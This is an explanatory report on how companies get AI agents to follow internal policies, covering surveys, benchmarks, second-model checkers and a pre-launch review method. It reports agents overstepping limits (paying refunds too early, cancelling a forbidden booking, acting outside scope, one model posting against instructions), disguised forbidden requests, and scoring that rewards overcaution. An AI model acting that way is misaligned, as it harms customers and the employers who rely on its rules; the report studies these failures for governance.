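EMA asked when companies check an agent's authorisation. Only 34% of respondents checked at the moment the agent acts. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. With standing permissions, nothing prompts a new check when the agent's task changes. Mascellino also reports that many stalled pilots kept their credentials and access to live systems. An abandoned agent poses a different problem from one whose task has grown, but both keep their permissions after the original reasons for granting them no longer apply.

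### What the surveys count

Four vendor surveys supply the figures that people quote most often about agents and company rules.

| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% |
| EMA for Cequence, published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
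| Harris Poll for Dataiku, July 2026 | 685 CIOs in eight countries | An agent violated business intent, policy or expectations, with actual impact | 31% |
| Salt Security, published October 2026 | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Confirmed or suspected that an agent did something the organisation had not intended, expected or explicitly authorised | 49.8% |

Headlines have blurred some of these results. The title of CSA's press release is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents had already discovered those agents by the time of the survey. EMA's 65% combines the 29% who reported a measurable impact with the 36% who caught a near miss in time. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* presents the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would make harmful cases much rarer than the survey found.

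Press reports have also simplified the Dataiku figure. TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* describes it as the share of CIOs who had seen an agent violate a policy and affect the business or a customer. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* describes the incidents more broadly, as an agent violating "business intent, policy or expectations" while operating within its technical parameters. Under this wording, an agent that fell short of expectations could count even if it broke no rule. A further 48% had caught such an incident before it did harm.

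None of these figures measures how often a builder failed to consult a policy. One reason is that no sponsor here sells a way to bring builders and the records team together. Token Security, whose business is finding unknown agents, paid for the CSA survey and helped write the questionnaire. Cequence sells enforcement at the moment an agent acts, which is where EMA found companies lacking. Wprost, a Polish magazine, points out a similar commercial interest at Dataiku, which sells tools for governing AI. The sponsors' interests don't make the answers false, but they influence what people get asked.

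The answers are also self-reported, by people who often can't see what they are describing. In the EMA survey, 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents. Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* reports that 90% of the CIOs felt confident that they had full visibility of their agents, including those built outside central IT. In the same survey, 81% said they had no control over agents that employees had built outside approved systems or never formally declared. (Wprost makes the milder claim that they lacked "full" oversight.) The 90% and 81% figures are hard to reconcile, although it is possible to see agents without controlling them.

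In Britain, 53% of CIOs reported a violation with actual impact, compared with 18% in the United Arab Emirates. The published figures also don't show whether this is because British companies have worse agents or stricter rules, or because their CIOs notice or admit more violations.

The biggest problem is the survey's wording. The Cloud Security Alliance defines a scope violation as an agent going beyond its intended task, authority or access boundaries. Suppose the manager's prompt limits discounts to 10% and the agent offers 12%. The agent has gone beyond its scope, even though the manager knew the rule and wrote it down. Now suppose the agent sends a polite reminder to a restaurant that is suing the company. It has done what she built it to do, so a respondent could truthfully say that it stayed within its scope. The survey figure therefore counts the first case, where somebody had consulted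 the policy, and can miss the second, where nobody had.

Dataiku's question is closer to the subject of this report, because an agent that stays within its technical parameters can still break a policy. Salt Security asked about actions that the organisation did not "intend, expect, or explicitly authorize", which would include almost any surprise, and it counted suspected as well as confirmed cases. In both surveys, the cause could equally be a missing rule, a model that failed to follow instructions or a wrong setting.

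To measure how often builders fail to consult policies that apply to their agents, researchers would have to take a random sample of launched agents and ask each builder which rules they had checked. They could then show the same agents to the policy owners, ask which rules applied, and compare the two lists.

### The case that companies know the rules but don't enforce them

In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, says that most organisations have policies and express confidence in them. He rejects the idea that companies lack awareness, and Mascellino quotes his conclusion that the gap is "between what's written down and what's enforced." On this view, consulting more policy owners would add more documents to the many that companies already have.

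Several results support him. In his survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access their tasks required. In the CSA survey for Token Security, 66% said they had clear guardrails defining an agent's boundaries. But when an agent exceeded its scope, only 11% blocked the action automatically, while 38% required human approval and 24% required a log entry. Stacker's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) reports that 91% of executives said their organisations had AI governance policies. The Financial Times' account of the missing second approval at AWS also fits his view.

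But Steffen's evidence comes from IT and security leaders, who are likely to know the policies because they wrote some of them. Their confidence in a policy doesn't show that the person configuring an agent, such as a sales manager, knows it exists. The policies in these surveys are also mostly about AI and access. A company can have an excellent AI policy and still fail to tell the people who build agents about its rule on customers in a dispute, because whoever wrote that rule would never think of it as an AI matter.

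The evidence for the other explanation is no more direct. When a company discovers an agent it didn't know about, its policy owners probably had no chance to comment before launch, but the builder may still have read every relevant rule. Workato's figures on agents without formal approval also don't show whether the builders had read the rules.

The AWS interviews suggest how both explanations can be true of the same agent. A team that stops asking for permission usually knows it is supposed to ask, but nobody enforces the rule. Because the team doesn't ask, it never hears from the people who could have told it about the rules it doesn't know. Enforcing the requirement to ask would then help with both problems, provided that the review involves more than the security team.

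The difference still matters for individual rules. The kitchen supplier could enforce the discount limit in its quoting system tomorrow, but it can't enforce the rule about disputes until someone in the legal department mentions it and supplies a list of names.

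## How well agents follow a policy once they are given it

Suppose the legal department does mention its rule about disputes and lists the restaurants involved. The sales manager now has all five rules and pastes them into her agent's prompt. This is the easiest step she could take, and it helps. In Wu and Gong's test, putting general rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95% to 41%, although the agents still lacked the facts needed to apply them.

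Whether an agent follows the rules depends on three things that are easy to confuse. Delivery means the policy's text reaches the agent, which is all that pasting rules into a prompt achieves. Adherence means the agent does what the text requires. Enforcement means something other than the agent blocks the action when the agent gets it wrong.

### Delivery, adherence and enforcement in a refund procedure

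Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested the three separately in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They work for Skilder, which sells a system that gives agents their tools and instructions one role at a time.

In one test, a business customer wants a refund after a service outage. A support agent without further guidance might simply pay it. The company's policy requires a sequence of steps that nobody could guess from general knowledge of customer service. The agent must check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent offers a 50% service credit. It may pay a refund, of at most $500, only if the customer has declined both offers.

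Six models each went through every scenario five times, for 30 runs per scenario in each agent set-up. One set-up gave the model all its tools in a single list, another had a coordinating agent pass the work to specialist agents, and another used Skilder's roles. The agents had to fetch the policy with a tool, and their instructions told them to do so.

Agents almost always retrieved the policy, but they often mishandled the case anyway. In the scenario that ended with the offer of an extension, they retrieved the policy in 89 of 90 runs but handled the case correctly in only 53. The main fault was that the model told the customer about the extension but never called the tool that records the offer. In the next scenario, the customer declined the extension and pressed for a refund. Agents retrieved the policy in all 90 runs and handled the case correctly in 48.

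A final scenario continued until a refund became valid. Here the researchers also tried a guard, which is software that rejects a refund until the ticket and both offers are on record.

| Set-up | Refund paid too early | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| All tools in one list | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Specialist agents | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder's roles | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| All tools in one list, with guard | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
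| Skilder's roles, with guard | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The guard stopped every early refund, as expected, since its makers wrote it for this rule. It did not make the agents better at the job. With Skilder's roles, it blocked an attempt in 12 runs, and the agent then completed a valid refund in only eight of them. The best result came from the plain list with a guard, which Stettler and colleagues report although it does not favour their product. The guard was a simulation of the product. With 30 runs per set-up, a difference of three is weak evidence.

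In another of their tests, the agent broke the policy even though the software guard worked. A customer demanded $1,200 from an agent with a $500 limit, and the agent was supposed to pass the request to somebody with more authority. Skilder's limit held in all 60 runs, but in nine of them the agent paid the customer $500 without the customer having agreed to accept the smaller amount. The software enforced the limit, but nobody had given it the rule about passing the request on.

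### Refusing what the company forbids

*Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested many more policies than the single refund procedure. The researchers, from the security company AIM Intelligence, BMW and three Korean universities, invented eight organisations: a carmaker, a city government, a bank, a healthcare provider, and companies in travel, telecoms, education and recruiting. Each organisation's chatbot had a system prompt containing a list of what it may do and a list of what it must not do. The carmaker's chatbot, for example, may quote crash-test ratings but may not discuss other manufacturers.

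Language models then wrote and screened 5,920 requests of four kinds, and seven models answered them.

| Kind of request | Number | Handled correctly (lowest and highest model average) |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly permitted | 384 | 97.5% to 99.8% |
| Permitted, but resembles a forbidden one | 2,177 | 80% to 97% |
| Plainly forbidden | 516 | 13% to 40% |
| Forbidden and disguised | 2,843 | 3% to 20% |

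The requests that resemble forbidden ones are safe and serve as controls. In one, a colleague has collapsed clutching his chest. The message sounds like a request for a diagnosis, but the user only wants the emergency unit's phone number and the right entrance for the ambulance. The disguised requests hide a forbidden question in a hypothetical story or an analogy.

The paper's abstract gives a range of 13% to 40% for adversarial requests. According to the detailed results, that range applies to plainly forbidden requests, and the results for disguised requests were much worse.

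The way replies were graded may partly explain these low scores. A reply to a forbidden request counted as correct only if the chatbot declined to answer and the rest of the reply broke no rule. This rightly fails a chatbot that refuses and then answers anyway, which accounted for 61% to 65% of the proprietary models' failures on disguised requests. But if a customer asks how the carmaker's SUV compares with a rival's and the chatbot describes only the carmaker's SUV, the reply could fail because it contains no refusal, even though most carmakers would welcome it. GPT-5, which had the lowest scores on forbidden requests, also ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, a setting the researchers chose to reflect realistic deployment.

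*Compass* mainly tests chatbots' answers. None of its chatbots could issue a refund or change a booking, so it cannot show how often an agent with the same prompt would take a forbidden action.

The researchers also tried the obvious fixes. Telling the model to "immediately refuse to answer" forbidden requests did not help. Across five models, no score on forbidden requests changed by more than about two percentage points, and seven of the ten scores fell. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on disguised requests from 20% to 34%, but lowered its score on permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones from 93% to 87%.

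Putting a small classifier in front of the chatbot had a much larger effect, both good and bad. Scores rose to about 97% on plainly forbidden requests and to between 54% and 61% on disguised ones. (The paper's text gives more than 96% for both, which its own figures contradict.) But only 35% to 38% of permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones still got a proper answer, so the system would probably have turned away the man with the collapsed colleague.

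Training the model worked better than changing the wording. Choi and colleagues trained a model on seven of the organisations and tested it on the eighth, the telecoms company. Its score on disguised requests rose from 0% to about 60%, and it stayed nearly as helpful on permitted ones. So models can learn to respect company prohibitions in general, without training on each company's rules.

### Several policies in one request

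In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from chatbots in real use. They found that 48% involved more than one policy, and that errors were about three times as common in those cases.

Suppose a customer with diabetes asks a chatbot which lunch to choose. One policy lets it describe the products, and another forbids personal medical advice. A good reply describes the lunches without giving medical advice. Refusing the whole request would be as wrong as including the advice.

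The researchers, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, created 900 such requests for 30 invented companies with 882 rules in total. For each request, they decided in advance what a reply had to include and avoid. Nine models with the full list of rules in their prompts got 33.1% of the replies wrong. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, at 16%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, at 49%.

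Five of the models were also tested with each request split into parts that involved one rule each, and they made errors in only 2% to 4% of cases. Length does not explain the difference, because the shortest quarter of the combined requests produced nearly as many errors as the longest quarter.

Seven of the nine models had the most trouble with requests that require another step first, such as an identity check before the chatbot reveals account details. A common mistake was giving the right information too early.

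The 33.1% figure describes requests that the researchers selected because they were likely to expose mistakes. Two models used for comparison erred on only 4% of requests that a language model wrote directly from the companies' policies, against 32% of those produced by the full method. However, the model that judged the replies missed 30% of the errors that human reviewers found, so the true error rate on the selected requests is probably higher than 33.1%. Liu and colleagues also put 90 requests to the public chatbots of three American cities, Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the replies wrong.

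The single-rule result in *Beyond Single-Policy* is hard to reconcile with *Compass*, in which models mishandled at least 60% of plainly forbidden requests. *Beyond Single-Policy* used newer models, did not require an outright refusal, and included rules that permit things as well as rules that forbid them. Nobody has run both sets of requests on the same models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. Recent models probably follow one clear rule in a prompt much better than *Compass* suggests, and have more trouble when rules interact.

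The sales manager's rules interact. An agent sending a single reminder to a restaurant has to keep the discount within 10%, make sure the recipient isn't on the list of people who refused marketing, and save a copy in the records.

### τ²-bench and the pass^4 measure

Researchers most often use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) to test whether agents follow written company policies when they act. It comes from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The agent under test receives a policy and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end, the test checks whether the company's database is in the state it should be. The successor, *τ²-bench*, covers an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and in its telecoms tasks the customer has to carry out some of the steps.

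In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket. He bought it more than 24 hours ago without insurance, so the policy forbids the cancellation. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a page of continuously updated results, describes a run in which the small model GPT-4o mini looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund, though the same model refused to cancel in another run.

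A single run shows little about how reliably an agent will handle a request it gets every day. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If an agent has a 90% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and its pass^20 is about 12%.

Researchers estimate pass^k from repeated runs of each task. If an agent completes a task in c of n runs, they count the ways to pick k runs from the c successes and divide by the ways to pick k runs from all n. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs scores 3/4 for pass^1, 3/6 for pass^2 and zero for pass^4. The test's overall score for each k is the average over all tasks.

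Real attempts are not independent in the way the simple calculation assumes. In *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), GPT-5.4 had a 64% success rate on single attempts at the airline tasks (pass^1) and a 46% rate of succeeding on all four attempts at a task (pass^4). If every task had been equally hard, pass^4 would have been only 17%. The agent must get some tasks right nearly every time and others hardly ever. This helps companies, because a company that has tested for the hard kinds of request can give them to people.

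### The newest scores

On 3 December 2026, GPT-5.1 had the best single-attempt score in OpenRouter's airline results, at 80.0%. It is far from OpenAI's newest model, and 16 other entries were within three points of it. Models have become much better at mathematics and programming since GPT-5.1, but this has had little visible effect on the airline scores.

The test itself may be part of the reason. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, runs it to compare those providers, not to rank models. Its checker looks for exact text, so an agent that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails if the answer key contains "23553". The simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too soon. In the original τ-bench, some answer keys contradicted the policy. A Princeton page on a corrected version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, mentions keys that required agents to cancel flights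 the policy did not let them cancel.

Other flaws raise the scores. When the right response is to refuse, an agent passes as long as it changes nothing in the database, even if it never helps any customer. OpenRouter points out that this favours overly cautious models. The 80% figure is therefore a rough guide and doesn't measure the share of a company's own customers who would be treated correctly.

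The airline policy in this test also fits in the prompt, but a real company's policies often don't. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) tests agents at an invented bank with 698 documents, including product terms and internal procedures. Each task requires an average of about 19 documents, which the agent has to find itself. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 (success on all four attempts at a task) of 20.6%, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026).

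At launch, the researchers also gave agents the right documents, so they didn't have to search. Success rose only to about 40%. Sierra concludes that agents struggle to understand and act on the information, as well as to find it. In this report's terms, most tasks still failed at adherence even when delivery was perfect.

The strongest agents in these runs searched again when the customer said something new, for instance that the matter was a medical emergency, because a different procedure might now apply. Weaker agents searched once at the beginning and then worked with whatever they had found. Builders of agents could encourage the habit of searching again.

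### A second model that checks the first

A second model could check for steps that an agent misses. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built such a checker in *POLICYGUARD*. Before the agent changes anything in the database, the checker reads the policy, a checklist for that action and the whole conversation. It then either allows the action or blocks it and lists what is missing. For example, if the agent tries to book a flight without having offered insurance, the checker returns an instruction to make the offer and ask the customer to confirm.

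On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were only 50 tasks, so Claude's six-point gain amounts to three tasks. The evidence for an improvement is stronger for the three models together than for any one of them.

Nearly all of the gain from the PolicyGuard checker came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three models got every one of these right in all four attempts. On the other 26 tasks, which required the agent to make a permitted change in the proper way, GPT-5.4 stayed at 19% and Gemini at 23%, while Claude rose from 50% to 58%.

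When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of the checker that used only the policy text, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded. Customers give their consent only in the conversation, so a checker that cannot read it cannot tell whether the customer confirmed a booking.

PolicyGuard also misses violations that don't involve changing data, because it runs only when the agent is about to make such a change. A telecoms agent may spend most of a call asking the customer to restart a phone or check a setting, in an order the policy prescribes, without touching the company's database. PolicyGuide, a later system from the same team, turns the policy into a map of steps. Each time the customer speaks, it checks the agent's position on the map and gives the agent the next step.

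| GPT-5.4, all four attempts correct | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Shop | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecoms | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The average across the three domains rose from 42% without a checker to 62% with PolicyGuide. Most of the gain came from telecoms, and the small gain for the shop could be due to chance.

Writing the policy out more clearly for the agent did not replace a second model that kept track of the steps. When the researchers put the map into the agent's own prompt and removed the checker, pass^4 on 40 telecoms tasks rose only from 25% to 33%, compared with 68% for the full system. On 40 shop tasks, it fell from 58% to 35%.

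They also checked whether agents in the telecoms conversations had followed the procedure, which τ²-bench does not check. Without a checker, only 35% of the runs that τ²-bench scored as successful had every required step in the right order. Of all 160 runs, 18% had both the right result and the right procedure. PolicyGuide raised that to 56%. A company whose policy requires an identity check could not rely on the ordinary score, because an agent that skips the check still passes if it fixes the right customer's phone.

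Neither system fully enforces policy. PolicyGuide blocks an unauthorised change once and explains the problem, but an agent that ignores the explanation and immediately repeats the action can get through. If the checker breaks down, the agent continues without it. The checker costs about $0.40 per conversation, which is affordable for a disputed refund but perhaps not for a question about opening hours. Kang and colleagues recommend against making such a system the only control on high-stakes actions.

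Checkers also make mistakes. In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked six openly available models to judge 225 requests against nine policies of a technology company. The best combination of model and method was right in 55% of cases and flagged almost half of the permitted requests. The requests were deliberately tricky, and these models are weaker than the ones in PolicyGuard. But a company that wants to run a cheap checker on its own machines would be choosing from models like these, and should test the checker on permitted requests before relying on it.

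### What developers train models to do

The companies that make the models also say how an agent should treat an employer's rules. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, compares the business that deploys the model to a relatively trusted employer. It says Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction from that business if there could be a legitimate reason for it, even if the business doesn't give one. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's.

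These norms settle some conflicts in the company's favour. If the sales manager's prompt limits discounts to 10% and a salesperson asks the agent for 20%, a model that follows either document should decline.

An agent may disregard a policy it finds for itself, because under the Model Spec, text in files and tool results has no authority by default. This default protects against prompt injection, but a builder who wants the agent to look up rules in the company's handbook should state in the prompt that the handbook is binding.

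Developers do not always get the behaviour they train for. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had posted publicly against its instructions. But even a model that followed its developer's norms perfectly would have learned only a general respect for employers' rules. The 10% limit is in a finance department email that no developer has seen, so the model could not know the number, though it might suspect from general knowledge of business that some limit exists and ask about it.

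### Which failures better models could cure

An agent that forgets to record an offer, or reveals account details before the identity check, has the rule and the facts but still breaks the rule. Better models may well make far fewer of these errors. On combined policies, GPT-5.5 made a third as many errors as DeepSeek-V3.2, and the experiment in *Compass* suggests that training a model to follow prohibitions carries over to new companies. But the airline scores have stayed flat, so a newer model won't necessarily do better.

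Making agents better at following policies does not help when nobody gave them the rule, as with the one about disputes, or when they lack a relevant fact, such as HR's restriction on the Team Reference Sheet. It also cannot reconcile the insurer's conflicting audit and privacy policies.

An outdated rule can do more harm when an agent follows it more reliably. The kitchen supplier's handbook still gives the old discount limit of 15%. An agent that always follows the handbook will apply that limit to every customer who asks for a discount, rather than only to some of them as a careless agent would.

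The number of violations also depends on how many actions an agent takes. An agent that follows a rule 99.9% of the time and sends 2,000 emails a day breaks the rule about twice a day. Finance might accept two discounts of 12%, but the lawyers would not accept two messages to restaurants that are suing the company. For that rule, the manager needs policy-as-code in the email system that blocks the messages even when the model makes a mistake.

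## How a review before launch can find the policies that apply

Someone has to find the rule about disputes before anyone can write it into the email system. Starting a review with what the agent can do is more reliable than asking its builder on a form which policies apply, because she can list only the ones she knows. A builder who has never heard of the company's refund rules still knows that she connected a refund tool, and the finance department can tell her which rules apply to it.

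Suppose a boiler repair company wants an agent for customer support. The agent will answer questions, look up accounts, update customers' details, book engineers and pay refunds. Its builder, who works in customer service, has put three rules in the prompt: check who the customer is, refund at most €150, and stay polite.

### Register the agent and its owner

The review begins with an entry in a register of the company's agents. The entry lists the agent's purpose, who built it, who supplies its model, and the name of one person who is responsible for it and can switch it off. If the entry lists only a department, such as "Customer Service", no one person will feel responsible when the agent goes wrong outside working hours.

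IMDA recommends that companies issue and track all agent identities from one central system, so that they can spot unusual agents and remove old ones. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, adds that companies should regularly compare this register with the agents that are actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it. This gives builders a reason to register their agents, because an unregistered agent can't connect to anything. It doesn't work for an agent that uses an employee's login, because the login identifies only the employee.

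The registers in both documents hold identities, roles and permissions. A company can add a field for the policies that apply to each agent. When finance changes its refund rule, it can then look up every agent that pays refunds.

### List everything the agent can reach

Next, the reviewer lists every tool, data source, recipient and account from the agent's settings rather than the project description. The boiler agent's description says that customers can "update their details", but the settings show that the update tool can change a customer's name, address, phone number and bank account.

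The list also includes things the agent can do but isn't supposed to. If its account can delete customer records, the builder should remove that permission, and then nobody has to review it. Recipients include the company that runs the model, because it receives every conversation.

Agents from vendors need a separate limit. According to a case study that IMDA published, the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts the agents in purchased software to that software by default. A vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly within its own product but not with everything else MSD uses. The restriction also keeps the list short enough to check.

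### Match each action to policies

For each action on the list, the reviewer asks what an employee doing it would have to check, record or get approved, and when the employee would refuse. The reviewer then searches the written policies for the answers, and must exclude old versions. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in another of IMDA's case studies, found that its agent for security questionnaires gave inaccurate answers when it drew on expired documents. The company solved this by recording each document's version and expiry date. People who search a policy library need the same information.

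A reviewer needs to check the actions in pairs as well as one at a time, because one action can change a fact that another action's rule depends on. To prevent fraud, the boiler company's finance department forbids refunds to customers whose bank details have changed in the past 14 days until finance has phoned them on their old number. The agent can change the bank details and pay €120 into the new account in the same chat. The builder missed this conflict because she had tested the two tools separately and both worked. An honest customer who had just switched banks would get the refund she asked for, but the company would have broken its own rule. Seven actions make only 21 pairs, so a reviewer can check them all in an afternoon.

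To find unwritten rules, the reviewer has to interview somebody who does the work now. Going through real cases and looking for odd choices works better than asking whether there are any unwritten rules, since most people will say no. Suppose the reviewer goes through last week's bookings with a dispatcher and notices that she sent an engineer who was 40 minutes away when another was free nearby. She explains that the customer had complained about the nearer engineer, and that dispatchers never send an engineer back to a customer who has complained about him. Nobody has written this rule down, and an agent that books the nearest free engineer would have broken it.

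The review of the boiler agent might produce this table:

| Action | Policy | Owner | Facts needed | Enforcement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show account details | Confirm the customer's identity first | Privacy | Result of the identity check | The lookup tool returns nothing until the check succeeds | The customer gives the right name but the wrong postcode |
| Pay a refund after changing bank details | For 14 days after a change, finance must phone the customer before any refund | Finance | Date of the last change, record of the call | The payment system holds the refund | Ask for both in one chat, then repeat with a change made 15 days ago |
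| Book an engineer | Never send an engineer the customer has complained about (unwritten) | Dispatch | Past complaints, with the engineer's name | The booking tool leaves him out | The nearest engineer has a complaint from this customer, then from a neighbour |
| Give advice on a fault | If the customer may smell gas, give the emergency number and hand over to a person | Safety | What the customer has written | A separate check on every message | "It smells of rotten eggs", then "Would a new boiler use less gas?" |
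| Email an answer | Keep a copy for six years | Records | Customer number and date | The email system archives every message | Look for a test message in the archive |
| Send conversations to the model provider | Only approved vendors may receive customer data | Security | Provider and country | The network blocks other providers | Switch to an unapproved model and see whether it connects |

The column for facts can reveal problems before anyone writes any code. If the complaints system stores only the text of a complaint, the booking tool can't identify the engineer it concerned. The company could add a field for the engineer's name, or have a dispatcher handle every customer who has complained.

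### Ask each policy owner to confirm, amend or object

The reviewer should send each owner only the rows that concern them, the full list of actions, and a question about what else a person needs to know before taking those actions. Owners are more likely to read a short document, and the list of actions lets them spot a rule the reviewer has missed.

An owner can confirm the row, amend it or object. Finance confirms the refund rule. Privacy amends its row, because the agent shouldn't even reveal that someone is a customer before the identity check. Safety objects to any advice on relighting a boiler. An objection has to name an action and a reason, so that the builder can remove that one action and launch the rest. If the builder disagrees, a manager with authority over both departments decides and records why.

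The company also has to decide what happens when an owner doesn't answer by the deadline. If it treats silence as consent, a busy department approves things it never read, but waiting for every answer means one person's holiday can block the project. A reasonable compromise is to launch the agent with the tool in question switched off.

Policy owners are likely to be too cautious, since they get the blame for a breach and little credit for a useful agent. Builders have the opposite incentive, so neither group should make the final decision. Owners may also know less about daily practice than their staff. The head of dispatch might have approved the booking tool without thinking of the rule about complaints, so the interview is still necessary even when the owner has signed off.

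### Record the enforcement and the triggers for a new review

Koch proposes recording each control on a form with seven parts: who acts, what kind of action it is, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence it leaves, and the accountable owner. The decision can be to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log the action. For the refund rule, the agent acts, the action is a refund, and it affects a customer's bank account. The condition is a change of details in the past 14 days with no recorded phone call. The decision is to escalate to finance, the evidence is a log entry with both dates, and the owner is the head of finance. A builder who can't fill in the condition or the decision doesn't yet have a rule that software could apply. Turning a completed form into working code and tests is a separate job.

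Some rows will have no reliable enforcement. For instance, a check for the smell of gas will miss some descriptions of it. The record should include these gaps so that the safety department can either accept the risk or keep the agent from handling faults altogether.

Finally, the company decides what will reopen the review. IMDA suggests reopening it after changes in the business or in regulation, worsening performance, or technical changes such as a new model or tool. It suggests a light check for small prompt edits and a full one for changes to the model or the agent's autonomy. Its examples don't explicitly include a change in the company's own policies, so the company needs to require policy owners to consult the register whenever they change a rule.

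ASD's ACSC describes an invented company that checks its purchasing agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent, and an attacker who takes over one of its minor tools can use the agent's broad access to approve payments. A check done only at launch would also miss the tools that colleagues later added to the sales manager's agent.

### Existing procedures that do part of this

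Many organisations already have to assess new systems. Each of the established procedures would identify some of the rules that apply to the boiler agent, so a company can build on them instead of creating a new one.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before a company uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, particularly with new technology. The company has to describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary, assess the risks and plan safeguards. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and review the assessment when the risk changes. The assessment would cover the identity check and the model provider well. It might reveal the refund rule if someone thought of fraud as a risk to customers. It isn't designed to find purchasing limits or customs about who visits whom.

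The EU AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems, but none of these duties requires them to search their own policies. The organisations must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. Public bodies and some private companies, such as banks that score loan applicants, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that books boiler repairs probably wouldn't be. The duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law took effect that July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

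ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, comes closest to requiring such a review. Under one control in its annex, the organisation determines where its other policies affect or apply to its objectives for AI. A company could use this control to justify the whole review. But the control covers AI objectives in general, so a company could also satisfy it with one document a year, without examining any particular agent. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an individual AI system, which is closer to the level of one agent, but it covers how the system may affect people and society, not whether it follows the finance department's rules. Koch, who worked from public summaries of the standards, argues that they set out responsibilities and processes but not rules that software could carry out.

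US federal agencies have a stronger procedure, called the authorisation to operate. Before a system goes live, a single senior official reviews its security and privacy plans, the results of an independent assessment and a list of known weaknesses. The official must formally accept the risk before the launch can go ahead, and can stop it by refusing. The assessment covers security and privacy controls, so it would include a rule about refunds only if the agency had added it. If a team adds an agent to a system that is already authorised, somebody has to decide whether the change is significant enough to reconsider the authorisation.

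Banks already keep an inventory of their statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay, and have people other than the developers check them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice of 17 April from the regulator of American national banks, announced new guidance on this practice, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, keeps the inventory, validation and governance.

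But the regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes their explanation that both are "novel and rapidly evolving." KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agencies planned to request information about them. A bank could still list its agents in its existing inventory, but it would need to add the policy questions itself. Validation mainly tests whether a model's estimates are sound, so it could miss that the boiler agent's refund broke the rule if the amount was correct.

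### What official guidance on agents asks for

National agencies have also published guidance specifically for AI agents. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May with ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart. The US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain are also partners. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. On that advice, the boiler company should probably not let its agent touch bank details at all.

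The agencies want companies to name who owns the risk of each agent system and to give agents explicit "do-not-do" rules. Their appendix of prerequisites includes one line on applying existing governance and organisational policies. They also recommend checking that an agent's use of tools agrees with documented security policies. But they give no method for finding the policies that apply, and this check can't find the dispatchers' undocumented custom. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, but somebody still has to find the policy and give it to that agent.

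IMDA pays more attention to internal rules, as its category of unauthorised actions shows. It gives a "nuanced data sharing policy" as an example of what makes a task complex and errors more likely. But its framework has no step for finding out which policies an agent needs to follow. A company could complete IMDA's risk assessment of the boiler agent, with careful answers about sensitive data and reversible actions, without learning about the 14-day rule.

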